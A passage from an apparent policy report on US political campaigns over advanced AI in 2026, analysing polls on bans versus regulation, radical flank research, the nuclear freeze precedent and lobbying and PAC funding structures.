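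## How the two camps argue in public

The old quarrel between doomers and ethicists was partly about what to tell the public, and campaigners still disagree about that. In March 2026, protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco office carried signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke about the processors that train AI models. Transformer noted that an AI-generated picture of the protest showed a much denser crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". More people would have understood that slogan than the joke about processors.

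### Messages and audiences

The prohibition camp talks most about extinction, and it likes to quote the industry. Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four, which is higher than the one-in-six chance of dying in Russian roulette. Warnings from executives can reach people who would never listen to an activist. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei's September essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

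Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He warns about both extinction and corporate power. He told reporters that people racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" and that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" must not write their own rules, Common Dreams reported. A voter who resents billionaires can agree with the second point and ignore the first. Sanders also said he would rather be called an alarmist than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel", which seems meant for parents.

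The regulation camp makes drier arguments to lawmakers and their staff. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, argues that as models become more powerful "it's harder to conduct oversight of them". The camp aims its national security arguments mainly at Republicans, and polling gives some support for this. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll report from the AI Policy Institute, which studies public opinion on AI, found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI. Republicans were also more likely to support government testing of models for security risks, by 65% to 56%.

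Messages about jobs and children are aimed at people who don't think much about superintelligence. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First defended them to Transformer as "the things that people are feeling right now", and added that such people may still believe in Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Blue Rose Research (2026) advises politicians to promise fairness in an economy that voters already consider rigged. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, combined several messages, warning of bioweapons, authoritarians and rogue AI hackers and asking for a pause on both AI models and data centres.

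Human control is the message the two camps can most easily share, because it doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Supporters of a ban take it to mean never building something nobody can control, while supporters of regulation take it to mean off-switches and audits.

### What the polls say about speed

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 63%. Pew offered a "not sure" option and got fewer "about right" answers, so some people who call the pace about right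 may have no view.

In other polls, people chose between safety and speed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives the poll's dates and sample size. Answers were similar in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

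| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026, US adults | Speed of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | Speed of AI's advance | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | What to do with powerful AI so that its safety can be assessed | Slow down 47%, pause 30%, same pace 14%, speed up 5% |
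| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | Safety 73%, staying ahead 23% |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Careful about 80%, rapid about 20% |

It is easy to tell a pollster that AI companies should be careful. When Fox also asked who should oversee the technology, only 24% chose Congress, while 28% chose the tech industry and 26% the states. Fox ran that poll before the Hugging Face attack, and by September 2026 most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to have a major role in setting standards. Still, a senator can't assume that the 80% who want care also want a particular federal law.

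The parties may also be moving apart. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in September, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought so. Two polls by different firms are weak evidence of a trend, but if Republicans did shift, they may have been following Trump, who spent September attacking calls for a slowdown.

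### A ban question beside a regulation question

The June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute shows how easily a pollster can produce a majority for or against a ban. The Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June and made them choose between pairs of policies, whose wording appears in its *AI Toplines* (2026). The "Ban" option would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved them safe. "Regulatory guardrails" would require safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models. "No regulation" would hold only users responsible for illegal activity.

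| Sponsor and date | What people judged | For the first option | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban, or guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |
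| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% | 9% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar plan for a pause and a permanent ban | 68% | 25% |

Support for practically the same ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. The published results suggest that the same people answered both questions. If so, at least 29% of the sample preferred a ban to no regulation and guardrails to a ban (63 + 66 − 100 = 29). The Institute concludes that voters were mostly rejecting the unregulated option, which seems right. Its questions about banning local data centres show the same pattern, with 57% choosing a ban when the alternative was centres without AI rules and 38% when it was centres with guardrails.

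The prohibition camp has two good objections to the 66–21 result. First, the ban in the question covers every system stronger than today's. That is a freeze, which is much broader than a ban on superintelligence, and even a ControlAI supporter might reject it. Second, the guardrails option promises to prevent AI from "evading human control". Few people would choose a ban if guardrails were certain to do that, but the two camps disagree about whether they can. A question that mentioned the experts' disagreement might produce a much smaller gap.

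Stricter wording seems to increase uncertainty more than opposition. Only 8% disagreed that companies should first demonstrate control, and 9% disagreed with the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), the source of the 69% in the table. But 24% were unsure about the prohibition, compared with 10% for the requirement to demonstrate control. The Institute did its survey four months before the other poll, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

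Opposition was higher when voters were asked about a specific plan. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar plan, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 25% opposed it, though 63% of Republicans were in favour. The firm released the poll on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, so voters were judging an outline.

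Offering a middle option also reduces support for stopping. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of 2,000 adults surveyed wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered both a pause and a slowdown, and only 30% chose the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely.

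A lobbyist can therefore accurately cite either 63% or 21% support for the same ban. Which figure is more useful depends on what Congress would otherwise do. If senators are considering a serious testing bill, the ban competes with guardrails, which were far more popular in this poll. If the alternative is Trump's preference for self-policing, the 63% is closer to the choice voters face.

### Which message changes minds

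None of these results shows which message persuades people. To test that properly, researchers would randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs or child safety, ask them all the same question about a bill, and compare the groups' answers.

The AI Policy Institute used random split samples for some questions, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. That 19-point range can't be attributed to messaging alone, because the questions also differed in the policy and the alternative they described. Some asked people to choose between two options, while others asked them to support or oppose one.

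A Future of Life Institute poll paired statements for and against control of AI. Respondents favored the statement about human control by 77% to 11%, the one about children and relationships by 73% to 15%, and the one about monopolies and concentrated power by 69% to 16%. But each statement combined several demands, and each faced a different opposing statement. The poll measured how many people already agreed, not whether the statements could change anyone's mind.

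These surveys are also too small to compare messages well. If 70% of people support a bill, a survey needs roughly 3,600 people per message to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain from one message (by the standard sample-size formula). A poll of 1,000 split into three groups would usually miss a gain that small.

The surveys do suggest what people worry about before anyone tries to persuade them. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether economic disruption or loss of human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption. But in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, the top reasons for not developing advanced AI were human extinction or enfeeblement, and concentration of power. The Institute had first described "superhuman AI" to respondents, which would have made them more likely to think of extinction.

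CBS and Quinnipiac found more worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI doing harm by itself. Casar warns of both, describing superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". In a discussion published by The Argument, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that voters see such dangers as theoretical until their own lives are affected. Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to change that.

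### How opponents use the split

The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, divides "AI Doomers" into effective altruists who want to halt AI and companies like Anthropic that say they can manage the danger. It says both camps want "the right people" in charge, but the prohibition camp doesn't want superintelligence built, whoever is in charge. Calling both camps doomers is useful to their opponents because it makes a request for an audit look like a step towards halting AI. It also makes a warning about extinction look like advertising for Anthropic. The Dossier says the fear helps to "hype" the company's planned share sale.

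The newsletter also accuses both camps of regulatory capture, meaning that large companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Basu reports the same suspicion among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. A company with billions in revenue can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, though high compute thresholds reduce this problem by exempting start-ups that train small models. The charge may apply more strongly to a pause than to audits. If Congress stopped all training above 10^25 operations, the leading companies could probably go on selling their existing models, while nobody else could train a rival. A permanent ban on superintelligence, however, would hurt the leading companies most, since they are the ones trying to build it.

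David Sacks replies more simply that companies that want everyone to slow down should slow down themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that they don't need Congress for that. This argument works against a chief executive who asks for a law and does nothing in the meantime, but it doesn't address the competitive pressure that AI employees described in their July letter. It also doesn't work against PauseAI or Public Citizen, which don't train models.

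Opponents use the China argument most often, and the public's response depends on what pollsters ask. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov put the argument to voters in five ways, and most rejected it every time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. A 2024 poll reported by TIME found similar scepticism. Yet 69% of respondents told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that competing with China on AI was important, and most people in the CBS survey wanted the United States both to slow down and to develop AI faster than China.

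Those two wishes are compatible only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is big enough that the country can give some of it up. The prohibition camp can use this to argue for a treaty, and the regulation camp can use it to argue for export controls. Opponents need only say that neither condition will be met.

### Trump's new name for AI

On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. He explained that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". He said of the technology, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Common Dreams thought he was unaware that superintelligence has a specific meaning in AI.

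The government's new vocabulary makes it harder to campaign against superintelligence. "Super intelligence" now includes chatbots, spam filters and software that reads X-rays, so a voter could take a call to ban it as a call to ban all of these. The CBS survey suggests such a ban would be very unpopular. Pollsters will have to define the word every time they use it. Campaigners can do the same, or say "AI that nobody can control", but then they lose a short name for what they want to ban.

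The legal effect should be much smaller, because a court applies the definition written into a law. Trump has also given the prohibition camp a statement to use against him. Supporters of fast development usually say they want American innovation or victory over China, but Trump said he wanted to encourage superintelligence. Casar replied the next day that experts were warning it could kill "countless numbers of people" and "Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". Casar's reply works only with listeners who assume that he and Trump mean the same thing by "superintelligence".

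### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years.

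PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack.

Transformer was more critical of the movement, arguing that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning about extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action. A radicalised young man who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone might see burning down a company's headquarters as the lesser evil. The Dossier goes much further and claims that "plenty of AI Doomers" have advocated "terrorist-like behavior", but it doesn't name any.

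People who believe the most frightening forecasts have reason to avoid violence as well as to campaign. An attack on one executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors in other countries. It would create sympathy for the victim and suspicion of everyone who shares the attacker's fears. That would make a ban harder to achieve, because the laws, treaties and inspectors it needs depend on public support.

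The public reaction also complicates Transformer's argument. The people who cheered on Reddit and Instagram were mostly outsiders, and the article compares them with the admirers of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health-insurance executive in 2024. They seemed to be angry at rich and powerful men, which doesn't require any belief about superintelligence. Within 48 hours of the attack, police arrested two more people for shooting at Altman's house, and they reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

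So the broader messages that Transformer recommends are also dangerous. Telling people that a few billionaires are ruining their lives may attract more people than talk of extinction does, but it also gives them someone to hate. One suspect's online posts cannot show which message is more dangerous. Campaigners who sincerely expect a catastrophe will not stop saying so, but they can direct their anger at laws and companies instead of individuals, and give frightened people something lawful and useful to do.

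## Whether a demand for a ban helps or hurts milder bills

Supporters of testing and audits can't stop other people from demanding a ban, so they have a practical interest in how that demand affects their own bills. A movement's radical members can increase or reduce support for its moderates, which sociologists call the radical flank effect.

### How a ban could help or hurt

A senator who has just heard about 20-year prison sentences may find compulsory audits mild. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The opposite effect, assimilation, happens when people judge a whole movement by its most extreme part. Opponents encourage this by calling both camps doomers. Demanding a ban could also affect milder bills through bargaining, publicity and the use of campaigners' time. Each mechanism should produce different evidence.

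| Mechanism | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Lawmakers defend a testing bill as the sensible alternative to a ban |
| Bargaining | Opponents of regulation offer a milder bill to head off the ban |
| Attention | News about the ban leads to more hearings and questions about AI risk in general |
| Taint | Opponents describe testing bills as a ban in disguise, and wavering members back away |
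| Division | Groups that might have backed one bill refuse to endorse each other's |
| Diversion | Sponsors, donors and volunteers leave the milder bills to work on the ban |

Bargaining works only if somebody fears that the ban might pass. To use invented numbers, a senator who dislikes all regulation might score no law at 0, a testing law at −2 and a ban at −10. If she thinks that a testing law would end the matter, she should accept it once the chance of a ban without it exceeds 20%. But if she suspects that a testing law would itself lead to a ban one time in ten, its average score falls to −2.8, and she should hold out until the chance of a ban without it exceeds 28%.

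A demand for a ban can lead someone who opposes one to support milder rules, if she thinks they would prevent a ban, or to oppose them, if she thinks they would lead to one. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a ban is unlikely for now.

### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in his work on the US civil rights movement. He wanted to test the belief that Black radicals had provoked a white backlash and harmed moderate organisations. He compared how much money seven groups received from outside the movement between 1952 and 1970, including gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations and companies. The groups ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

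*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews Haines's book and summarises its findings on funding. Outside income for the moderate groups generally rose from 1957, and income for the whole movement rose dramatically in the 1960s, but income for the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' funding.

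Waging Nonviolence (2022) calls the theory "fairly well demonstrated in history", which is too strong for this evidence. As Morgan points out, 46% of the income figures are estimated or missing. Haines also argued that the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers made moderates more acceptable, but he had no income data for either. And the moderates' income might have grown without any radicals, because the movement as a whole was winning sympathy.

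According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s went to two moderate groups, the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). This fits Haines's account, but Ford would also have made these grants if it had always preferred those two groups.

Haines's argument about legislation is more relevant to AI bills. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, when many Black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods. Both laws met demands that moderate groups had long made. Officials may have chosen the moderate option because they saw a more radical alternative, though it is hard to separate the effect of radical demands from that of the crisis.

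### Experiments on tactics and agendas

Experiments can avoid this problem by holding everything else constant. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately.

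In the first experiment, an animal rights group wanted either kinder farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or used tactics like blocking offices and dousing meat trucks with blood. In the second experiment, a climate group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

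This is how support for the second, moderate group changed. The agenda figures are simple averages of the published means.

| Change in the first group | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| From moderate to radical tactics | 5.01 to 5.25 | 69.3 to 73.2 |
| From a moderate to a radical agenda | 5.11 to 5.15 | 71.0 to 71.5 |

Radical tactics made the moderate group look less extreme, and participants identified with it more. The gain was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments, and similar for Republicans and Democrats. A radical agenda made almost no difference to support for the moderate group, although in the animal rights experiment it made participants identify with the group somewhat more.

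A demand for a ban is a radical agenda, and the climate study found no clear effect of a radical agenda on milder proposals. But the study tested agendas less strongly than tactics. Participants rated the violent tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones, but the one-year deadline only 26 points more radical than the 15-year one. If the benefit to moderates grew in proportion to these differences, the radical agenda should have added about two points. It added half a point, and with this sample the true effect could plausibly be anything from a two-point loss to a three-point gain.

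Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. People who hear about a radical group in March and a moderate one in June may remember only that activists are extreme.

### Climate protests

The best-known positive result outside the laboratory comes from Britain. Ostarek and colleagues polled people before and after disruptive protests by Just Stop Oil in 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The Fund has an interest in this finding because it has helped finance disruptive groups like Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news could have caused some of the rise.

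Other research is less encouraging. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reading about blocked transport and damaged infrastructure reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax and did not help the moderate group. Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protest hurt the activists' own reputation but did not reduce support for the wider movement or for climate action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

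The effect may also depend on the audience's politics. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They tested whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes towards the more moderate Fridays for Future. For about a month after coverage increased, articles in both left- and right-leaning outlets were kinder to the moderates than the researchers would otherwise have expected, as were comments at left-leaning outlets. These gains did not last, and comments at right-leaning outlets were more hostile during that month.

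The German result should still worry anyone who needs Republican votes in the Senate, even though people who comment on news sites are not typical voters and party made no difference in the American experiments.

Publicity also has drawbacks. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the group got far more press than larger organisations, but much of it was about disruption and crime. Almost as many articles were filed under tennis as under climate change. The *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots" in 792 of its 2,506 articles mentioning the group. The government and right-leaning papers also tried to link the group to the Labour Party.

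Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against Britain's plan to reach net zero emissions, and it forced politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues call its effect on support for the climate movement ambiguous. They also say that surveys taken around real events provide very little evidence of a flank effect, in which a radical group changes support for moderate ones.

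### How far this applies to a ban

Most prohibition groups pursue a drastic demand by ordinary means, such as briefing congressional staff, collecting signatures and supporting bills. The climate research is mainly about people who block roads or break things, and it would be a mistake to treat the Sanders–Casar bill as that kind of protest.

A ban also differs from the radical agendas in the experiments because it is fairly popular with voters. In the animal rights study, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 out of 7 when it wanted to end all meat-eating. Majorities support a ban on superintelligence in polls, though not when the poll offers guardrails as an alternative. The ban is radical mainly by Washington's standards, so any contrast effect would have to work on lawmakers and their staff.

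Nobody in these studies was a lawmaker. A senator knows more about the details of bills than an online survey respondent, and also has to consider donors, party leaders and a president. Bills also compete for floor time, unlike two activist groups in an experiment. The research gives little reason to believe that demanding a ban hurts milder bills, as the regulation camp might fear, or helps them, as the prohibition camp might claim.

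### The nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable modelled its campaign on a more hopeful precedent, the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. It launched the seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development in the week of 30 November 2026. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. He sees the pause as preparation for regulation, not just as something to bargain away.

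The original freeze campaign began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) credits the campaign's success to a demand that was simple, ambitious and bilateral. Forsberg thought most of the public avoided campaigns about single weapons because these involved technical arguments and one-sided concessions.

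Activists first put the nuclear freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. There, 59% of voters approved it, and it won even in places that Reagan carried. In 1982, voters in ten states and the District of Columbia considered it, and it lost only in Arizona, according to the Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*. It was also endorsed by 800 town meetings and 17 state legislatures. Retired admirals, unions and Hollywood celebrities joined the campaign, and Lovely cites the historian Henry Maar's judgement that religious groups were its most important backers.

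Congress was much harder to win over. In August 1982, the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one that supported Reagan's approach to arms talks. After Democrats gained seats that November, the House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. The Senate rejected a freeze that October by 58 to 40.

The House resolution would only have urged the president to negotiate, without stopping warhead production. Later in May, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. Since 278 of the 435 members had voted for the freeze, at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the missile (278 + 239 − 435 = 82). Some may have wanted the MX as a bargaining chip, but the freeze vote also let members show concern while the arms build-up continued. A resolution deploring superintelligence could likewise let members show concern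 today while its development continues.

Serious arms control did follow. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons. The deal failed partly because Reagan refused to accept limits on his missile-defence programme (The Korea Times, *Scrap nukes before our luck runs out*, 2026). In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, and a treaty reducing long-range weapons followed in 1991.

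Neither treaty was the freeze that Forsberg had asked for. Lovely nevertheless writes in *Help me launch Obsolete*, an appeal for his book, that the movement got Reagan to "about-face on arms control". The timing partly supports him. Reagan's speeches became more conciliatory in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't explain the whole change. Reagan was about to run for re-election, and the freeze was popular.

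But Reagan had already proposed eliminating the intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before the movement reached its peak. Historians can also point to his hatred of nuclear weapons, Soviet economic weakness, American rearmament and Gorbachev's willingness to make concessions. These explanations overlap, and a president rarely admits that protesters changed his mind, so the movement's influence is hard to establish. A review published by Air University Press welcomes a history that gives anti-nuclear activism a larger part in the end of the Cold War, but finds the link between the activists' ideas and Gorbachev's decisions difficult to prove.

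Conservatives remember the freeze differently. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, calls those who want to freeze AI the technology's "most dogmatic opponents" and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Reagan objected in 1983 that a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its build-up and leave it with less reason to negotiate. On this view, the treaties came because the United States refused to freeze.

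The same objection applies more strongly to a country that pauses AI alone, as the United States would under the Sanders–Casar bill. Forsberg made her freeze bilateral partly to avoid this objection. Anyone who models an AI pause on the nuclear freeze should probably copy its bilateral requirement first.

Lovely is right that a blunt demand can bring in people whom technical arguments don't move, and the referendums are good evidence of this. The case is much weaker evidence that a demand to stop produces milder laws, because the treaties had too many other possible causes. The limits have also proved fragile. Since the New START treaty lapsed in February 2026, no binding agreement has capped the long-range nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow deploy.

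### Congress and the ban in 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, two of the main testing bills, were proposed before the ban. The ban therefore cannot have prompted either, though it may have changed their prospects.

The lobbyist Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI provides the clearest documented example of using the ban as a contrast. He asked for something more measured than the Sanders–Casar bill, which placed his side between the bill and doing nothing. His refusal to endorse the bill also fits the prediction that demanding a ban causes division.

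In Congress, the closest example is Ted Lieu, who promoted his kill switch bill while rejecting a slowdown. But he was rejecting slower development in general rather than a ban on superintelligence, and there is no sign that the contrast won his bill any votes.

A conservative columnist who worked in nuclear command made a similar argument outside Congress. His Townhall column, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), appeared three days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He argues against demanding that America freeze frontier development "while China scales", but calls for rigorous testing, a legal power to shut systems down, and licences for the most capable models. Few people in the regulation camp would object to these measures. He draws his lessons from nuclear treaties, so he may have proposed these measures without thinking about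 the ban.

There is more evidence that demands for a ban taint milder bills, some of it from powerful people. House Speaker Mike Johnson cited China in arguing against both a moratorium and hasty rules. On 13 September Trump dismissed a reporter's question about whether the industry should slow down or face stricter regulation, and the next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse.

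None of them needed a ban to make the association. Sanders and Casar had announced their plan by then but had not introduced the bill, and Trump and Vance were reacting to Amodei, who opposes even a pause. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* likewise recasts Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators and international talks as a demand for "unilateral disarmament". If opponents describe the mildest proposals this way, the regulation camp would gain little protection by persuading Sanders to drop his bill. That is an inference, but it fits the order of events better than the idea that milder proposals were well received until the ban came along.

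No opponent of regulation is known to have said, publicly or in a leak, that a testing law was worth accepting to prevent a ban, so there is no evidence of bargaining. The Associated Press described Sanders's ban in December alongside proposals for audits, incident reports and kill switches, but it quoted no lawmaker who used the ban to argue for or against the other proposals. Lawmakers may well make such arguments in private.

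The campaign for a ban also seems to have drawn little effort away from milder bills so far. Ro Khanna cosponsors the ban and is planning a narrower bill of his own. Food & Water Watch, which has a large membership, is petitioning for the ban, and its volunteers have limited time, but it is doubtful that they would otherwise have spent that time on the FRONTIER Act.

The ban's effect on attention is especially hard to isolate because other events were drawing attention to AI at the same time. Sanders wants the ban to become a campaign issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said at the launch (quoted in Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). But the July hacking had already alarmed people. Then, within about two weeks in September, Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay, Sanders and Bannon appeared at the same event, and the bill came out.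 *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, in The American Conservative, attributes calls for Congress to cancel its recess to the resignation and the essay, a week before the bill came out.

A rise or fall in support for testing bills in October would not show whether the demand for a ban had helped or hurt them. People who have explained their thinking tend to credit something other than that demand. Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, cited Amodei's essay. Nat Purser, who lobbies for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she had become more optimistic about federal rules because the public was more engaged and several states had passed laws.

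A pollster could at least test the contrast effect on voters by having a random half of the sample read about the Sanders–Casar bill before judging a bill requiring AI testing. To detect an effect as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found for tactics, the poll would need about 800 people in each half, a small expense for a lobbying campaign.

Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates gain most when they openly separate themselves from the radicals, and that opponents can cancel the gain by convincing people that the two are one group. Steinhauser has tried to make that separation, while Trump's allies have tried to convince people that it doesn't exist. Groups like the Future of Life Institute can't really separate themselves from the radicals, because they campaign for a prohibition and also sign letters asking for audits.

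## Money, lobbying and elections

In 2026, two networks of political committees together spent well over $100 million to shape AI policy through the midterm elections. One wanted strict rules for AI companies and the other wanted light ones, but both got most of their money from tech. Neither campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Known spending by the groups that want a ban was much smaller and went mostly toward reaching lawmakers and the public directly.

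### Charities, advocacy groups and super PACs

US law allows different kinds of organisation to do different things with their money.

| Organisation | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | Usually private, and can deduct gifts from tax |
| Advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed if this is not its main activity | Usually private |
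| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates or coordination with them | Public |
| Ordinary PAC | Not its purpose | May give to candidates, within limits | Public |

Anthropic formed an ordinary PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Each employee may give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). That is too little to matter much compared with a super PAC, which can take $25 million from one person.

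Advocacy nonprofits can also run issue advertisements, which discuss a political topic without asking viewers to vote for anyone, as CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* explains. These can be hard to distinguish from campaign advertisements. In February 2026 Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit that wants stronger AI safeguards, announced advertisements supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn while she was running for governor of Tennessee. The advertisements would highlight her work on children's online safety, Birnbaum wrote in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

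Many campaigns combine two or more of these forms. The Center for AI Safety is a charity, and its Action Fund does the lobbying. Public First Action has linked super PACs. According to Protos, Irreplaceable has an Education Fund and an Action Fund, which suggests the same arrangement as the Center's.

Organisations that employ federal lobbyists report their lobbying spending to Congress every quarter, but they generally don't have to count advertising or the cost of getting the public to write letters. A group can therefore run a large campaign aimed at Congress and report a small lobbying budget.

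### How supporters of a ban reach Congress

ControlAI's campaign has three steps, and all the numbers are ControlAI's own:

1. Its staff, under US director Connor Leahy, brief lawmakers of both parties and their aides on the risk of extinction and the case for a global prohibition. It claims more than 100 briefings since mid-2025.
2. It helps people write to their elected officials, and claims more than 195,000 messages. Local "Citizens Chapters" bring these supporters together.
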